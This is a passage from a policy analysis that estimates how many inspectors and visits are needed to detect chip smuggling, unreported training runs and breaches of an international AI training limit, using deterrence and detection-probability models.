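Suppose a reseller diverts 1,000 chips to China at $31,000 each, about the price in the Supermicro case, and a fifth of the $31 million is profit. Suppose also that the reseller is an established company that expects a fine of half the legal maximum, or $31 million, if caught. The deterrence condition then requires a detection probability of 20%.

A front company may own nothing that a government can seize. If inspectors catch it, its owners keep the profit and lose only the cost of setting up another company. Suppose that cost is $3 million, and the company sells 80 chips a month, earning about $0.5 million a month at the same profit per chip. It breaks even after six months. To make such companies unprofitable, inspectors have to close them within six months on average, which takes about two random visits a year to each.

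At two visits per buyer a year, a list of 500 buyers would require 1,000 visits. If officials could narrow the list to the 50 newest buyers with few assets and unusually large orders, 100 visits would be enough.

Export controls can be useful without stopping every shipment. Each route that inspectors close reduces the flow of chips, and smugglers have to pay for a new one. Inspections can also be somewhat late and still detect smuggling, because the chips will still be missing when inspectors arrive. A site with a 20% chance of a visit each year has a 49% chance of at least one visit over three years. An early visit is still better, since the company may keep shipping chips until someone stops it.

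### Duties on known companies

A domestic law might require a company to report a large training run and test the model before releasing it. Suppose a company could gain $20 million by hiding the run and skipping the tests, and would lose nine times as much in fines and canceled contracts if caught. The required detection probability is then 10%, the same as for an exporter facing the maximum fine. If the company's customers don't care and it would lose only $5 million, the required probability rises to 80%. Publishing inspection results could therefore deter violations more than hiring more inspectors would.

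The regulator also has other sources of information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notification before giving a developer access to a large cluster. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

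If such checks caught half of all unreported runs, they would exceed the 10% target before inspectors visited anyone. But they don't work for a company that trains models in its own data centers, and a customer could divide its work among several providers. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on companies that own their chips. They could visit these companies' offices as well as their data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests interviewing staff, auditing training records and possibly reviewing code at the offices.

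If the law requires tests before release, inspectors should find an unreported run before the company releases the model. Finding it later can still lead to a fine, because a known company will probably still be there to pay it.

### A limit on training

The gain from breaking an international limit is hard to express in money. If a state would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from a secret model, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of 50%. But leaders may misjudge the risk of being caught or accept it, and one forbidden model could defeat the agreement. A verifier would therefore want a high chance of catching a violation it failed to deter.

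Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence that the other side is complying as an example of what a verifier might consider sufficient. The chance of detecting a violation needed to reach that confidence depends on how suspicious the verifier was before the inspections. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors then find nothing. The government can be 90% confident of compliance if the inspections had a 74% chance of detecting a violation. If it had put the chance of cheating at 50%, the inspections would need an 89% chance. A detection probability of about 90% therefore seems a sensible target for two rivals with little trust in each other.

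Inspectors also have to find the violation in time for someone to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one ahead of the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader stays paused until it detects the violation and carries out its response. The leader has to restart before the violator catches up. Otherwise the violator can end up better off than if it had complied, even though the violation was detected.

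If a forbidden training run takes three months, and governments need one month to assess the evidence and stop the run, inspectors have two months to find it. Under the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an accused country has only 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

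However, the council can order such an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, so the quick procedure would work best in other countries.

The time available for a response may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that compute keeps growing during a pause, so the same lead takes less time to close. A country that would need 12 months to catch up using its current chips might need less than four with 3.3 times as much compute, which is about a year's growth at recent rates. An inspection schedule that was adequate in the first year could therefore be too slow in the second.

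### What published proposals specify

Few proposals for AI inspections specify how likely inspectors should be to catch a violation. Shavit's plan is the main exception, with a 90% detection probability, monthly monitoring periods and an estimate of 232 inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart instead set a goal of making violations much harder through verification and enforcement, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. This standard is useful for judging technical restrictions, but it doesn't determine how often inspectors should visit.

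The draft treaty is much more specific about procedures. Countries would have to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, in addition to continuous monitoring at declared sites. But neither the treaty's articles nor the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief sets a detection rate or a number of inspectors.

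### Twenty inspectors and 500 sites

In this illustrative scheme, a verifier has a list of 500 declared sites. Twenty are large, with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents each, 80 are medium, with 10,000 to 100,000 each, and 400 are smaller. The verifier has 20 inspectors in five teams of four. On each visit, two inspectors count racks and check serial numbers, one examines the power and network equipment, and one reviews the records of what the chips did.

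Each team makes 20 visits a year. That allows two weeks for each visit, including preparation, travel and the report, and leaves 12 weeks for training and vacation. The five teams make 100 visits in all.

If they spread these evenly and visited no site twice, every site would have a 20% chance of a visit each year. But a violation at a large site could involve a hundred times as many chips as one at a small site, so the verifier gives the large sites more visits:

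| Group | Sites | Visits per year | Average visits per site | Chance that a six-month violation meets a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 40 | 2 | 63% |
| Medium | 80 | 32 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Small | 400 | 28 | 0.07 | 3% |

With no repeat visits, a medium site would have a 40% chance of a visit each year and a small one 7%. Allowing repeats, so that a site could be inspected again after a visit, lowers these chances to 33% and slightly under 7%.

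The last column follows from random timing. A large site gets two visits a year on average, so a six-month violation meets one on average. The number varies, and the chance of no visit at all in those six months is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63%. More generally, the detection probability is

1 − e^(−v × t × q)

where v is the average number of visits per year, t is the time in years during which inspectors could find evidence, and q is the chance that a visit reveals the violation.

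### What improves the scheme most

In the next table, one feature of the scheme changes at a time. Unless otherwise noted, the violation lasts six months, any visit during it reveals it, and the evidence disappears when it ends.

| Change | Large site | Medium site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 63% | 18% | 3% |
| Visits reveal only half of violations | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| The violation lasts one month | 15% | 3% | under 1% |
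| The verifier doubles its staff to 40 | 86% | 33% | 7% |
| The verifier reserves 20 visits for alarms that catch half of violations | 78% | 57% | 51% |
| Evidence lasts for a year after the violation | 95% | 45% | 10% |

At large sites, keeping evidence for a year helps most. A six-month violation is then detectable for 18 months, which has the same effect as tripling the staff. For a one-month violation, the chance of detection at a large site rises from 15% to 89%. But this doesn't make detection faster. Inspectors may find a forbidden training run long after the model is finished, so lasting evidence helps more with export controls and domestic duties than with a training limit.

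Alarms help most at medium and small sites, which inspectors rarely visit. Even an alarm that caught a tenth of violations would raise the detection probability at a small site from 3% to 12%. At a large site, the probability would fall from 63% to 60%, because the visits reserved for alarms are taken from the random draw. These figures assume that inspectors arrive before the evidence is gone and that 20 visits are enough for all the alarms, including false ones.

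The verifier can save visits by starting with steps that take less work. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then carrying out a focused investigation. If doubts remain, the verifier could demand a more intrusive check, a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. Clarification alone would probably resolve many false alarms.

Power meters partly determine whether alarms could be fast enough for a training limit. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods mistake other work for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) is more encouraging. It tests a method on modeled day-long power traces from operators who try to conceal training, checking each trace in five-minute pieces. One rule raises an alarm when more pieces look like training than chance would explain at a site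 that isn't training. It flagged 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six.

A real data center would be a harder test. The researchers tried four ways of concealing training, using only a single chip, and didn't run four others on hardware. Some permitted work also looks like training and sets off the detector. Even if the method took days instead of hours, it would still be much faster than waiting for a random visit.

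Inspectors would then have to reach the site quickly. The draft treaty suggests they should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A verifier that relied on alarms would need a team ready to leave at any time, so the five teams could take turns being on call.

### How many inspectors each rule needs

The next estimates also use 20 visits per team. For export controls, the target is a 20% chance of detection within a year at each of the 500 sites, on the assumption that counting chips reveals any shortage. For domestic duties, the target is 10% within six months at each of the 100 large and medium sites, and visits are assumed to reveal only half of violations because chip use is harder to check than chip counts. For a training limit, the target is 90% within two months, and the table is based on the optimistic assumption that any visit during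 a forbidden run reveals it.

| Rule | Sites covered | Visits per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | All 500 | 112 | 24 |
| Domestic duties | 100 large and medium | 42 | 12 |
| Limit of 10^27 operations | 20 large | 276 | 56 |
| Limit of 10^26 operations | 100 large and medium | 1,382 | 280 |

Twenty inspectors would almost be enough for export controls if they spread their visits evenly. Adding two visits a year to each of 50 suspected front companies would raise the total to 212 visits, which would take 44 inspectors. Enforcing domestic duties would take the fewest inspectors, but only if a company would lose its reputation or important customers over a violation. If the required probability of detection were 80% instead of 10%, the regulator would need 132 inspectors.

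The training limit requires far more visits because its deadline is short. The verifier has to visit every site nearly 14 times a year, or about once every four weeks. If visits revealed only half of violations, it would need twice as many.

Alarms would reduce this number only if they were very good. In the 20-inspector scheme with 20 visits in reserve, alarms would have to catch 87% of violations at large sites on their own to raise the two-month detection probability to 90%. Random visits would add little within two months, so the inspectors' main job would be to confirm alarms and check that nobody had tampered with the meters.

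The number of sites to inspect depends on the compute threshold. At full speed, a three-month run of 10^27 operations takes about 127,000 H100s, which only a large site has in this example. A three-month run of 10^26 operations takes about 12,700, and many medium sites could do that.

The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. If developers need a sixth as much compute each year to get the same performance, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold has to fall tenfold in about 15 months. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold reduction a year, at which the tenfold fall would take about 25 months. A verifier that started with 56 inspectors could therefore need 280 within about two years. The draft treaty would restrict research on better algorithms partly to prevent this.

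More inspectors wouldn't solve the problem of undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

Five visits per inspector per year is a cautious assumption compared with existing inspectorates. The IAEA makes roughly 3,000 inspections a year and had about 280 inspectors in 2021, or about 11 inspections per inspector. At that pace, 20 inspectors could make over 200 visits a year, about as many as 40 inspectors make in the illustration. A BIS officer abroad makes far more checks a year, but they are much shorter.

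The BIS enforcement budget request for fiscal year 2027 comes to about $450,000 per position, including support staff and other expenses. At that rate, 20 inspectors would cost roughly $9 million a year, or $90,000 a visit, and 280 would cost roughly $126 million. The alternative is to build verification into hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts think this would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The optimists' estimate is low enough to justify trying hardware verification before a government commits to hundreds of inspectors.

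An international inspectorate could also take a long time to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded. An AI agreement that took even three years to reach could start with the wrong threshold and far too few inspectors.

### Inspectors who stay at the site

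Once a site needs a visit every four weeks, stationing inspectors there may take fewer people than sending teams. Two resident inspectors at each of the 20 large sites would total 40, compared with 56 in traveling teams. They would also learn what normal work at the site looks like, and could investigate an alarm within minutes.

Scher and colleagues mention two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspection staff are on site. The draft treaty would go further at data centers by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about a week.

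Putting one inspector from each country at all 500 sites would take at least 1,000 people. The treaty would reduce that number by moving chips into fewer buildings, and small owners would use theirs remotely. Cutting the 500 sites to 100 would let 200 inspectors staff them during working hours. Moving the chips might cost their owners a lot, but it would make every other kind of inspection easier.

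Keeping one inspector on duty at a site around the clock takes about five people, given 40-hour weeks and time off, so the 20 large sites would need about 100. Cameras and network taps could cover the nights at much lower cost.

Resident inspectors would still need a way to tell forbidden training from permitted work. If the available methods aren't good enough, the draft treaty would require operators to turn the chips off, with inspectors or other approved methods continually confirming that they stay off. A shutdown is much easier to check, but few operators would accept one for long.

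Inspectors who work in the same building for years may also become friendly with the people they check. The verifier could rotate them and send a traveling team to repeat some of their work without notice. Companies might object more strongly to resident inspectors than to occasional visitors, because residents have more time to learn trade secrets. Belfield notes that fears about trade secrets led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby against an inspection agreement for biological weapons in the 1990s. Belfield recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, and Baker and colleagues say it may be practical to limit verification to operations with hundreds of thousands of chips. Under either suggestion, fewer companies would have a reason to object.

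If an inspectorate of 20 stationed eight resident inspectors at four large sites, it would have three teams left to make 60 visits to the other 496 sites, instead of 92. The chance of catching a six-month violation at the remaining large sites would fall from 63% to 48%. An export control office or a domestic regulator would do better to keep those eight inspectors traveling.

Resident inspectors at the largest sites make more sense for a training limit, but a violator could respond by linking two medium sites with 64,000 chips each. Random visits under the original scheme would have only about a 12% chance of reaching either site within two months, so the verifier would also need power alarms or network taps at the medium sites.
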